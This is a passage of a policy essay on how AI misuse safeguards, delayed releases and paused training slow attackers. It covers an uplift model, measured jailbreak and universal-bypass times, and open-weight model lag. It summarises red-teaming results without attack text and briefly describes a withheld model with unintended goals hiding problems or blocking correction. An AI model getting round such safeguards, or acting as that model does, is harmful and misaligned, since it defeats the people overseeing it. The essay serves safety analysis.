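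If the chip controls delayed Kimi K3 by several months, they also delayed every small group waiting for a free model of that quality. But this delay lasts only until a developer in any country publishes an equally capable model, and controls aimed at China don't stop an American or European company from doing so first.

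## Safeguards on AI models that anyone can use

A criminal gang that can't train its own AI model can open an account with a company that has already trained one. These companies therefore add misuse safeguards, which are meant to stop a model from helping with serious harm. These safeguards leak too, and government testers have found a way past them in every system they have examined, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The safeguards' value depends on how long it takes to get past them and how many people get caught trying.

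### What an attacker has to get past

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set of safeguards. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Smaller AI systems called classifiers read each request and answer, and block the dangerous ones. The developer suspends and then bans users who keep sending suspicious requests, and uses identity checks to make it hard for them to open new accounts. In the worst cases, staff review the record and report the user to the authorities. The developer also pays people to report ways around the safeguards, called jailbreaks, and retrains the system every 24 hours to resist known ones.

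Refusals and blocks slow an attacker down, because each useful answer takes more tries. Each extra try is also another suspicious request, which raises the chance of a ban or a visit from the police. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's new model, Astra, refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking in the company's own test set, compared with 59% for the previous model. If every try had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 tries per answer instead of two or three. But tries aren't independent, because someone who finds wording that works can use it again.

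### The uplift model

Clymer and colleagues turn this lost time into an estimate of uplift, the added risk of harm that comes from the model being available. They consider novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the person puts more than two weeks into it. The model needs seven inputs:

| Input | Meaning | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
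| a | Attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| D | Expected damage per successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| f(t) | Distribution of the time people will invest | Expert judgement |
| p₀(t) | Chance of success after time t with no model | Expert judgement |
| p₁(t) | The same chance with an unprotected model | Expert judgement and tests of the model |
| Q | Requests a novice makes per week to an unprotected model | Expert judgement and tests of the model |
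| E(r) | Time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests | Attacks by a test team |

The expected harm per year is

R = a·D·∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral gives the average chance of success across people who will invest different amounts of time. It gives R₀, the risk with no model, when we use p₀, and R₂ when we use p₂, the success curve for a model with safeguards. The uplift is R₂ − R₀.

The curve p₂ comes from shifting p₁ to the right:

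p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)

Someone who needs answers to r requests takes r/Q weeks to get them from an unprotected model. Safeguards add E(r) weeks to that time.

The published formula for R₀ contains p₁ where the definitions require p₀, evidently a misprint. Using the formula as printed would mean subtracting the risk of an unprotected model, so any safeguard that stopped anyone would give a negative uplift, as if releasing the model were safer than not having it.

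To measure E(r), experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team (people paid to attack the safeguards) tries to get useful answers to them. When testers would have been banned, the developer tells them but lets them continue, and adds the delay a ban would have caused. A second team measures that delay separately.

### A worked example

Suppose a novice's attempt succeeds after exactly 8 weeks with an unprotected model, 12 weeks with safeguards and 20 weeks with no model. At 15 requests a week, the novice would need 120 answers over the 8 weeks. If the novice works 40 hours a week and evading the safeguards takes 80 minutes per answer, the safeguards add four weeks.

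With these fixed times, the integral is the share of people who keep trying long enough. In the first row of this table, persistence is exponentially distributed with a mean of four weeks, so the share still trying after t weeks is exp(−t/4). In the second row, the share is 2/t from week two onwards, which has a much longer tail.

| Persistence | Succeed, unprotected model | Succeed, with safeguards | Succeed, no model | Fall in successes | Fall in uplift |
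|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 13.5% | 5.0% | 0.7% | 63% | 67% |
| Heavy-tailed | 25% | 16.7% | 10% | 33% | 56% |

With ten attempts a year and $1 billion of damage per success, the safeguards in the first row lower the uplift from about $1.3 billion a year to $430 million. Those in the second row lower it from $1.5 billion to $670 million.

The safeguards prevent between eight and nine successes per 100 attempts in both rows, but the rows differ in how many successes remain. Under the exponential assumption, someone who has worked for eight weeks is as likely to quit in the next four as someone who has just started. Under the heavy-tailed assumption, people who have lasted eight weeks are mostly stubborn, and only a third of them quit in the next four. With the same safeguards, a developer that has promised to keep risk below a fixed level could keep that promise under the first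 assumption but far exceed the level under the second.

Monitoring can also stop attackers who don't give up. Suppose the monitoring that comes with the safeguards gives each attacker a 5% chance of being caught each week. Over 12 weeks, it catches 46% of them. In the heavy-tailed case, successes then fall from 25% to 9%, a drop of 64% instead of a third. The uplift model counts a ban as lost time and doesn't count arrests, so it probably undervalues safeguards that lead to them.

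It also assumes that the same number of people make an attempt whether or not the model exists. If more people try because the model is easy to misuse, the true uplift is larger. If evading the safeguards took more than 12 weeks, a sensible attacker in this example would do without the model, and the uplift would be zero.

### How long would-be attackers keep trying

The results for gun waiting periods fit an intention that fades with a half-life of about six days. If people planning mass harm lost interest that fast, only about 4% would still be trying after four more weeks, and the safeguards in the example would nearly solve the problem.

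There isn't much reason to expect that. By Clymer and colleagues' definition, someone who loses interest in a plan for mass harm within a few days hasn't made an attempt. The people who remain after two weeks are the patient ones, much like the gun buyers who still intended to die when the wait ended.

There is very little direct evidence about how persistent attackers are. Clymer and colleagues leave f(t) to expert judgement and offer no data for it, although their worked example shows how much depends on it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI models, argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others until they give up, get caught or find one that complies. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured it.

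The closest figures are Kaplan's for jihadi plots in the United States, which lasted about 270 days on average. If the length of attempts followed an exponential distribution with that mean, 81% would last the 8 weeks needed with an unprotected model and 73% would last the 12 weeks needed with safeguards. The safeguards would reduce successes by only 10%, and the uplift by 37%. To halve successes, they would have to add about 27 weeks.

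Kaplan's average may be too high or too low for this purpose. Arrests cut most of the plots short, and his data omit plots that people gave up on. Many of the plots he counted also involved groups using ordinary weapons, whereas the uplift model concerns novices working alone, who have nobody to keep them going when the work goes badly.

Evidence about substitution may transfer better than evidence about fading intention. An attacker who can't get help with a weapon that would kill 1,000 people might turn to an ordinary weapon and kill ten, which makes r 0.01. Sri Lanka's pesticide restrictions saved lives in much the same way. This argument fails if the substitute is another AI model of about the same ability, since r is then close to 1.

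### A bypass that works for everyone

A way round a model's safeguards can be a shared bypass, which works for everyone once one person has found and published it, whereas someone who climbs over a bridge barrier leaves it in place for the next person. A shared bypass breaks the uplift model's assumption that attempts are independent, because E(r) drops for every attacker on the same day.

How long it takes before someone posts a bypass depends on everyone looking for one, most of whom mean no harm. Suppose 10,000 hobbyists each have a one in 10,000 chance per month of finding a bypass and posting it. A single hobbyist would take centuries on average, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of them succeeds in the first month.

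How much a published bypass matters depends on what it lets an attacker do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has drafted a severity scale with four parts: how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others can find it. In Anthropic's example, a bypass that lets a model discover Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw, so p₀ in the uplift model has risen to equal p₁.

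Clymer and colleagues simulate a bad case, in which a universal bypass appears and the safeguards stop working completely. In their example, the risk crosses the acceptable threshold three months later. The delay exists because attackers still have work to do. Someone who starts on the day of the bypass needs eight weeks, and someone halfway through an attempt begun while the safeguards worked needs another four. The developer commits to dealing with any rising risk within a month, which is fast enough on these numbers. It would do this by repairing the safeguards or, if that fails, by restricting access to the model.

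The three-month figure comes from illustrative settings, and a developer whose estimated risk was already near the threshold would have less time. The calculation also assumes that a novice gains nothing by asking more than a fixed number of questions a day. Someone who got past the safeguards for one afternoon could ask hundreds of questions and save the answers. Saved answers would be less useful for laboratory work, where the most important questions are often about what has just gone wrong.

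For computer attacks, a month could be far too long. OpenAI reports that Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack. With such help, the weeks of work an attacker needs, which give the developer time to respond, may shrink to days or hours. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't suit harms that happen this quickly, and they leave the problem open.

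Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts one very public test of how fast a developer can respond. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon then got it to identify several software flaws and to show how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it withdrew Fable 5 for everyone. It restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

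That took 19 days, which is within Clymer and colleagues' month, although it took a government order to get the model withdrawn. The bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. A bypass that unlocked the model's most dangerous abilities might take longer to repair, and attackers would have more reason to hurry.

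### How strong the safeguards are

The UK AI Security Institute measures the strength of a model's safeguards by how long an expert needs to find a universal bypass, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. For biological misuse, the time rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Experts needed only a publicly known weakness to bypass the first model's safeguards but had to use a new attack on the second.

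By itself, a seven-hour delay would lower the number of successes by only about 4% in the exponential version of the worked example. To add the four weeks assumed there, a novice would have to take 160 hours, or 23 times as long as the expert. The institute expects novices to take far longer than the expert, but a novice who can copy a published bypass needs only the time to find it. Most of the delay's value therefore depends on keeping bypasses secret and repairing them quickly.

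Safeguard strength also varies widely by subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives a jailbreak time of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers have put most of their effort into biology, and the institute suggests that topics with few innocent uses are easier to defend. More capable models aren't automatically safer. General ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack among models in one public competition.

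Safeguards against malicious hacking were catching up by 2026. Institute testers needed six hours to develop a bypass that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious hacking request they tried, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. A public contest to bypass Fable 5's safeguards drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of effort, and it produced two narrow bypasses but no universal one, SC Media reports.

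Finding no universal bypass in 1,000 hours still allows a rough estimate of how long one takes to find. If contestants needed 333 hours on average, they would have only a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000. The average is therefore probably more than 333 hours, or about eight working weeks, at least for people as skilled as the contestants. That would be a formidable barrier for one person, but a weaker one against a crowd. Even if a bypass took 10,000 hours on average, 1,000 people who each spent ten hours looking would together find one on average.

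In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks against four leading models and estimated how much an attacker using its tools would spend to find a bypass that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The attacks found no such bypass for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and the estimated cost for each was above $14,000. The estimate was under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $58 for Grok 4.5. A skilled attacker would probably do better than the automated tools. A novice, as Clymer and colleagues define one, could afford $14,000, but that figure is a lower limit and the true cost could be much higher.

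These differences limit what any one careful company can achieve. Suppose the best model's safeguards raise an attacker's time to success from 8 weeks to 12, but success takes only 9 weeks with a slightly weaker rival that has almost no effective safeguards. Attackers will use the rival, so the safeguards delay them by one week instead of four. In the exponential case, 10.5% of attempts then succeed instead of 5.0%, and the safeguards reduce successes by 22% instead of 63%. Open-weight models set a similar limit because users can remove their safeguards.

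### How much a model helps a novice

Safeguards can prevent only as much harm as the unprotected model would have added. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much unprotected models help with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 they randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models, with the safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked on five tasks that together simulate the process of producing a virus.

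Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In effect, the trial measured one point on each of the curves p₁ and p₀, after 156 hours in the laboratory (about four full-time weeks), and found no sign of a gap there. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The AI group did better on some other measures. 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. They also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

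Only nine people finished, too few to support strong conclusions. The trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, so the work was much harder than they expected, with or without AI.

If models helped this little, safeguards could prevent little. Suppose an unprotected model shortened the 20 weeks in the worked example to 19 instead of 8. With exponential persistence, the uplift would be about 0.2% of attempts instead of nearly 13%, and even perfect safeguards could prevent no more than that 0.2%.

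Other results point to a larger effect. In a study by the UK AI Security Institute, non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan compared with people using the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, which may explain most of the difference between the two studies. The institute also found that novices who used the model more during laboratory work were more likely to succeed, though these novices may have been more motivated. Hong and colleagues found no such pattern.

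The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and their users had only four hours of training with them, which suggests that the uplift is larger today. But the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. A model can't help much with that, so it may save a smaller share of the attacker's total time than any laboratory trial would suggest.

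### The cost to everyone else

Nearly all the people that safeguards interrupt mean no harm. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Suppose the figure is 4% and one session in 100,000 is malicious. Even if the safeguards caught every malicious session, only one interruption in 4,000 would stop an attacker.

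Anthropic accepts many of these false alarms on purpose. It sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The classifier it added after the Amazon report blocks even more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

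A blocked request to Fable 5 goes to an older, weaker model, so the user normally still gets an answer, though a worse one. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer paddo (2026) cites a direct measure of this loss. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, on a test of general computer tasks unrelated to hacking. Paddo also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the older model that receives blocked requests. Those attackers switched to another route, but a less capable one, which is how a leaky control with a high s and a low r should work.

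Defenders often lose the most from these safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers aim to block penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to break into its own network and find the weak points. Only the client's permission distinguishes this from a crime, and a classifier can't easily check that. OpenAI likewise warns that Astra's safeguards will sometimes slow or stop legitimate security work. Safeguards shorten the exposure window by delaying attackers, but they also lengthen it if they make defenders take longer to repair flaws.

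These burdens can be reduced without weakening the safeguards, which isn't true of a gun waiting period because every buyer has to wait. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%. The company evidently decided that most of what it had been blocking was safe to answer. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor and also refuses fewer harmless ones.

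Companies can also check who is asking. Organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply for a version of Anthropic's latest model with fewer restrictions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). This helps a hospital or security firm with enough staff to handle the application, but is less likely to help a student or a volunteer who maintains software that thousands of companies depend on.

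## Holding dangerous AI capabilities back from general release

A company that checks who is asking still lets the public use most of what its model can do. It can also keep a dangerous capability from nearly everyone for a while, for example by releasing a model in stages, giving it only to selected partners, or selling access without publishing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The delay ends when another developer reaches the same capability and publishes its own weights. Until then, it affects all attackers, including patient ones who would outlast any safeguard. It does little to wear down any particular attacker, so most of its value depends on what defenders do with the time.

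### Lasting denial or time to prepare

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI's founder, Alexandr Wang, argue for stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading at all. They warn that AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release new pathogens, that some terrorists would try, and that a single success could be a catastrophe. The three would deny malicious actors access by tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and building safeguards into the models.

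In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts that some AI capabilities are dangerous but thinks trying to withhold them indefinitely will fail. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. Only a few companies can afford the computing clusters that train the most advanced models, so a government can keep track of them. But a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, gets cheaper every year after someone first reaches it. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class cluster today can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later.

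Toner compares this with a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. At first, governments could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become both more invasive and less effective. She thinks nuclear technology has fortunately not developed this way. Kemp's history of the centrifuge suggests that it partly has, since he considers the basic machine within reach of nearly every state. But a bomb still needs kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

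Toner would treat the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an adaptation buffer, a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Operators of power grids and water systems could rework their security. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and pay for vaccines that work against many pathogens. Holding a capability back lengthens the buffer. Forecasting it earlier does too, with the advantage that nothing is withheld.

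Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have a stronger case where no defence is expected soon. A universal flu vaccine could take many years, so a buffer of a few months would make little difference. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, or that several new threats may arrive together. In practice the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Toner also supports targeted efforts to slow the spread. She differs mainly in planning for when those efforts fail.

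### How fast a cost barrier wears away

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a level, at a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later the rate is 4.7-fold. If a task costs C when a model first manages it, an attacker can spend B, and the cost falls k-fold a year, the attacker can afford it after

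T = ln(C/B) / ln(k) years

Suppose the task first costs $3 million in computing and the attacker has $30,000, the most that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice.

| Yearly fall in cost | Time until the attacker can afford the task | Time added by making it ten times as expensive |
|---|---|---|
| 75-fold | 13 months | 6 months |
| 13-fold | 22 months | 11 months |
| 4.7-fold | 36 months | 18 months |

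If the rate slows steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years, the attacker waits about 16 months. A tenfold rise in cost adds only months to the wait, and another tenfold rise adds about the same, so extending the delay through cost alone gets expensive very quickly.

According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), the 13-fold figure is for the cost of running models. It excludes the cost of training them, so it supports Toner's claim about how quickly others can reproduce a capability only indirectly. According to Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), the figure comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and the main data begin in 2023. Costs fell 16-fold to 19-fold a year on mathematics but only 7-fold to 10-fold on games, and the rate for hacking or laboratory work could differ from both.

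An attacker also has expenses that don't fall 13-fold a year, such as failed attempts, human labour and, for a biological weapon, a laboratory and materials. A low price doesn't help someone whom the model refuses, so the relevant price is that of the cheapest model that will comply, often an open-weight one. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

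### How long the buffer lasts now

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no company can close an attacker's account or repair the safeguards. A reasonable measure of the buffer is therefore the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a given level of capability and an open-weight model matching it.

The newest estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). It measures an open-weight model's lag from the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as well on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. But 29 of those days had passed since its weights came out on 4 November. Defenders had a buffer of only 64 days at that level of ability, because anyone could download the model once the weights were out.

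Earlier flagship models lagged by 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) and 95 days (Kimi K3) at release. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, came out on 1 December, 175 days after Claude Fable 5 had reached its score. But Kimi K3.1 Pro had already scored higher than Fable 5 by then, so Fable 5's lead over open models had lasted 148 days at most.

Estimates for hacking are longer. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, and Epoch AI have both measured it:

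| Estimate | Ability measured | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General | average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | 2 months at release, 3 months a month later |

According to The Decoder, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models' lag in hacking at six to ten months through most of 2025, and the institute warned that the narrower gap since then leaves defenders less time. Barry's later estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses different tests, so its higher figure doesn't mean the gap has widened again. Both estimates came before Kimi K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI describes the average gap in general capabilities since January as similar to the difference between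 GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which is still substantial.

All of these estimates leave out models that companies keep to themselves. Anthropic had used the first version of its Mythos model internally since 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project. That was 105 days before Fable 5 went on sale. If the early Mythos was already about as capable as Fable 5, Anthropic had that capability up to 253 days before anyone could download it.

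Anthropic's caution deserves only part of the credit for the 105 days. Holding a model back delays open-weight developers only if they learn from it once it is public, for example by training on its outputs. If a share u of their progress depends on learning from public models, holding one back for 105 days delays them by about 105u days. With u = 0.3, the value used earlier for Chinese labs, an attacker waiting for open weights might have been delayed by only about 32 days, although the public had to wait the full 105 to use the model.

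### Whether defenders use the time

In the exposure model, delay averts harm only if the defence isn't delayed by as much. Suppose a defence needs 12 months of work at full pace, and each month that attackers have the capability before the defence is ready carries a 1% risk of disaster. A government lengthens the buffer from four months to seven.

| Defensive work during the buffer | Exposure, 4-month buffer | Exposure, 7-month buffer | Risk averted |
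|---|---|---|---|
| Full pace | 8 months | 5 months | 3 points |
| Half pace | 10 months | 8.5 months | 1.5 points |
| None until attackers have the capability | 12 months | 12 months | 0 |

More generally,

harm averted = h · v · ΔD

where h is the monthly risk, ΔD is the extra delay and v is the pace of defensive work during the buffer, as a share of its pace afterwards. With v at zero, a disaster comes three months later but is just as likely.

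Project Glasswing is the best test so far of how large v is. Anthropic gave a limited number of partners access to Mythos before the public so they could look for flaws in important software. Large organisations seem to have worked quickly. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Companies usually disclose a flaw once they have a fix, so the rise probably reflects repairs as well as discoveries, although customers still have to install the fixes. Glasswing may not explain all of the rise, because other people were also using AI to find flaws by then.

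The record is much worse for the flaws in Anthropic's own public ledger. In November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed, or about 4%, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Even if all 217 had been fixed in a single month, fixing the rest at that rate would take almost two years.

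The count may be too pessimistic. Maintainers can fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger, some of the reports must have been recent, and a simple count gives a trivial flaw the same weight as a critical one. If maintainers repaired the most dangerous flaws first, they prevented more than 4% of the harm. But the numbers leave little doubt that the bottleneck is repair rather than discovery. Many maintainers are volunteers, and more reports from a better model won't give them more time. Paying people to write and check repairs would probably raise v more than another few months of restricted access.

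Time to fix these flaws is also running out. If open-weight models remain six or seven months behind in hacking, one should match Fable 5, released in June, around the turn of the year. Attackers could then use it to search the same software for flaws.

Attacks had already increased by then. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of these breaches probably involved AI.

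The timing fits the open-weight lag. With a lag of four to seven months, anyone could by September have downloaded a model about as good at hacking as the best public ones from between February and May. The centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. If so, few of them depended on the obscure flaws that Glasswing partners were looking for, and the victims needed to take precautions that security specialists had recommended for years. Toner's proposal to train and support infrastructure operators fits this problem better than giving a stronger model to experts.

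Edelman reports in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* that polls in June and September found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But the September poll came before the October breaches, and a poll of individuals could easily miss attacks on companies.

None of this proves that restricting Mythos failed, because the autumn could have been much worse if criminals had been able to use Mythos since February.

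### Six weeks of delay for two or three days

Delaying a model's training seems stronger than delaying its release, since a company that only delays release can keep improving the model in private. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his reasons. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

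The AI Futures Project estimated with a model that the median net delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities is two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the gross delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The figure is so small mainly because research at the company did not stop. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) explains the mechanism for a related idea, a limit on how good pretrained models may become. While the limit holds, researchers keep finding better training methods, and they can keep improving existing models through post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions. When the limit ends, the company applies everything it has learned at once and returns to near its old path. The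 paper calls the unused progress an overhang.

A simple formula gives a sense of the size:

net delay = D(1 − g)(1 − c)

Here D is the gross delay, g is the share of normal progress that continues during it, and c is the share of the lost progress that the company later makes up. With D = 42 days, g = 0.8 and c = 0.7, the net delay is 2.5 days. These values are illustrative, and the AI Futures Project's model is far more detailed, but two fairly ordinary assumptions can eliminate nearly all of a six-week delay.

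Even the gross delay may be less than six weeks. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next few weeks on post-training anyway. Amodei says the company delayed the run deliberately. Outsiders can't check either version without knowing the original schedule.

The company also wanted time to secure the next model's weights, and the two or three days don't measure that benefit. If thieves stole the weights, every other control on that model would fail at once. The weights are at risk from the day Anthropic has them until its security is good enough to protect them. A six-week delay shortens this period by up to six weeks if the security team works at full pace, even if dangerous capabilities in general arrive almost on schedule.

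Other ways of slowing development do much better in the same group's models. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

| Measure | Milestone | Modelled postponement |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
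| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | Rapid AI-driven acceleration of AI research | about a year |

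In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe the last estimate as rough. It assumes that the cap starts in January 2027.

A waiting period before each new model is used can delay a distant milestone by longer than the period itself. Researchers get each model's help later, so they also build its successor later, and the delays add up over several generations. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model and estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays don't grow further because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he had hoped for.

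They and Lifland used the same model, so their agreement is not an independent check. Nobody can test that model against past cases, because AI research has not yet been automated. Lifland stresses that the ranges around his medians are wide. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), so a low estimate for Anthropic's delay helps its case for stronger measures. The ranking of the measures is more believable than the exact number of days, because a single delay to one stage of training leaves most research untouched, while a cap on computing directly limits the experiments researchers can run.

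A cap on AI R&D compute works immediately. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine it with waiting periods, whose benefits they expect to last longer. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also leave their followers with less to copy or steal.

### The case for releasing models sooner

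Toner's argument for adaptation covers misuse. She is much less confident that people could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, because nobody has experience with that. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that holding models back from the public may do more harm than good when the danger is AI escaping human control or a small group using AI to seize power.

A company that withholds a model still uses it, including to build the next one. If the withheld model has goals its makers didn't intend, it may pass them on to its successors. By the time a much more capable successor is tested for public release, it may be able to hide the problem or prevent people from acting on it. On this account, the danger comes from the company's own use of the model, so a test before public release comes too late.

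Delay also leaves outsiders knowing less. Politicians, journalists and independent researchers form their views from the models they can use, and those models would be months out of date. The company's staff would have access to capabilities that nobody else had. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the same group, illustrates this argument but isn't evidence for it. In the scenario, this gap is one reason that governments fail to act in time.

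Publishing test results would provide some of the missing warning without giving anyone access. Partners can also try a restricted model, as they did in Glasswing. According to the essay, this is probably not enough, because people learn more about what a model can do from a full release, and many more of them pay attention. That seems right for public awareness, but the 4,866 outstanding reports suggest that wider access would mostly have added to the backlog of software repairs.

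The larger jumps in capability that the essay warns about depend on how a company holds models back. Suppose a company finishes a slightly better model every month. If it releases each one four months late, the public gets the same small steps on a later schedule. If it withholds four models and then releases the fifth, the public has to adapt to five months of progress in a day. A steady lag avoids most of this problem, but halting releases until some condition is met does not.

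The essay concedes that delaying the first models with a real risk of enabling a catastrophe probably reduces the danger from misuse in the short term. But it put that risk as quite low for Mythos, and tentatively concluded in June that Anthropic should have released the model soon after training it. It finds the effect of delay on misuse over one to five years unclear, because a public release lets many more defenders prepare. The benefit of early release again depends on v. Early release helps if those defenders start working when they get the model, but the ledger suggests that many of them can't keep up even with the reports they already have.

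The essay treats faster AI research elsewhere as perhaps the greatest downside of early release, because competitors can use a public model for their own research or train on its outputs. It still favours release overall, though without much confidence. It advises against delaying public release unless the company also slows internal development and use.

Anthropic's recent steps follow part of that advice. Delaying the training run slows development, and the 14-day wait limits how the company uses a new model internally. But the AI Futures Project expects the training delay to gain only days and the wait only weeks.

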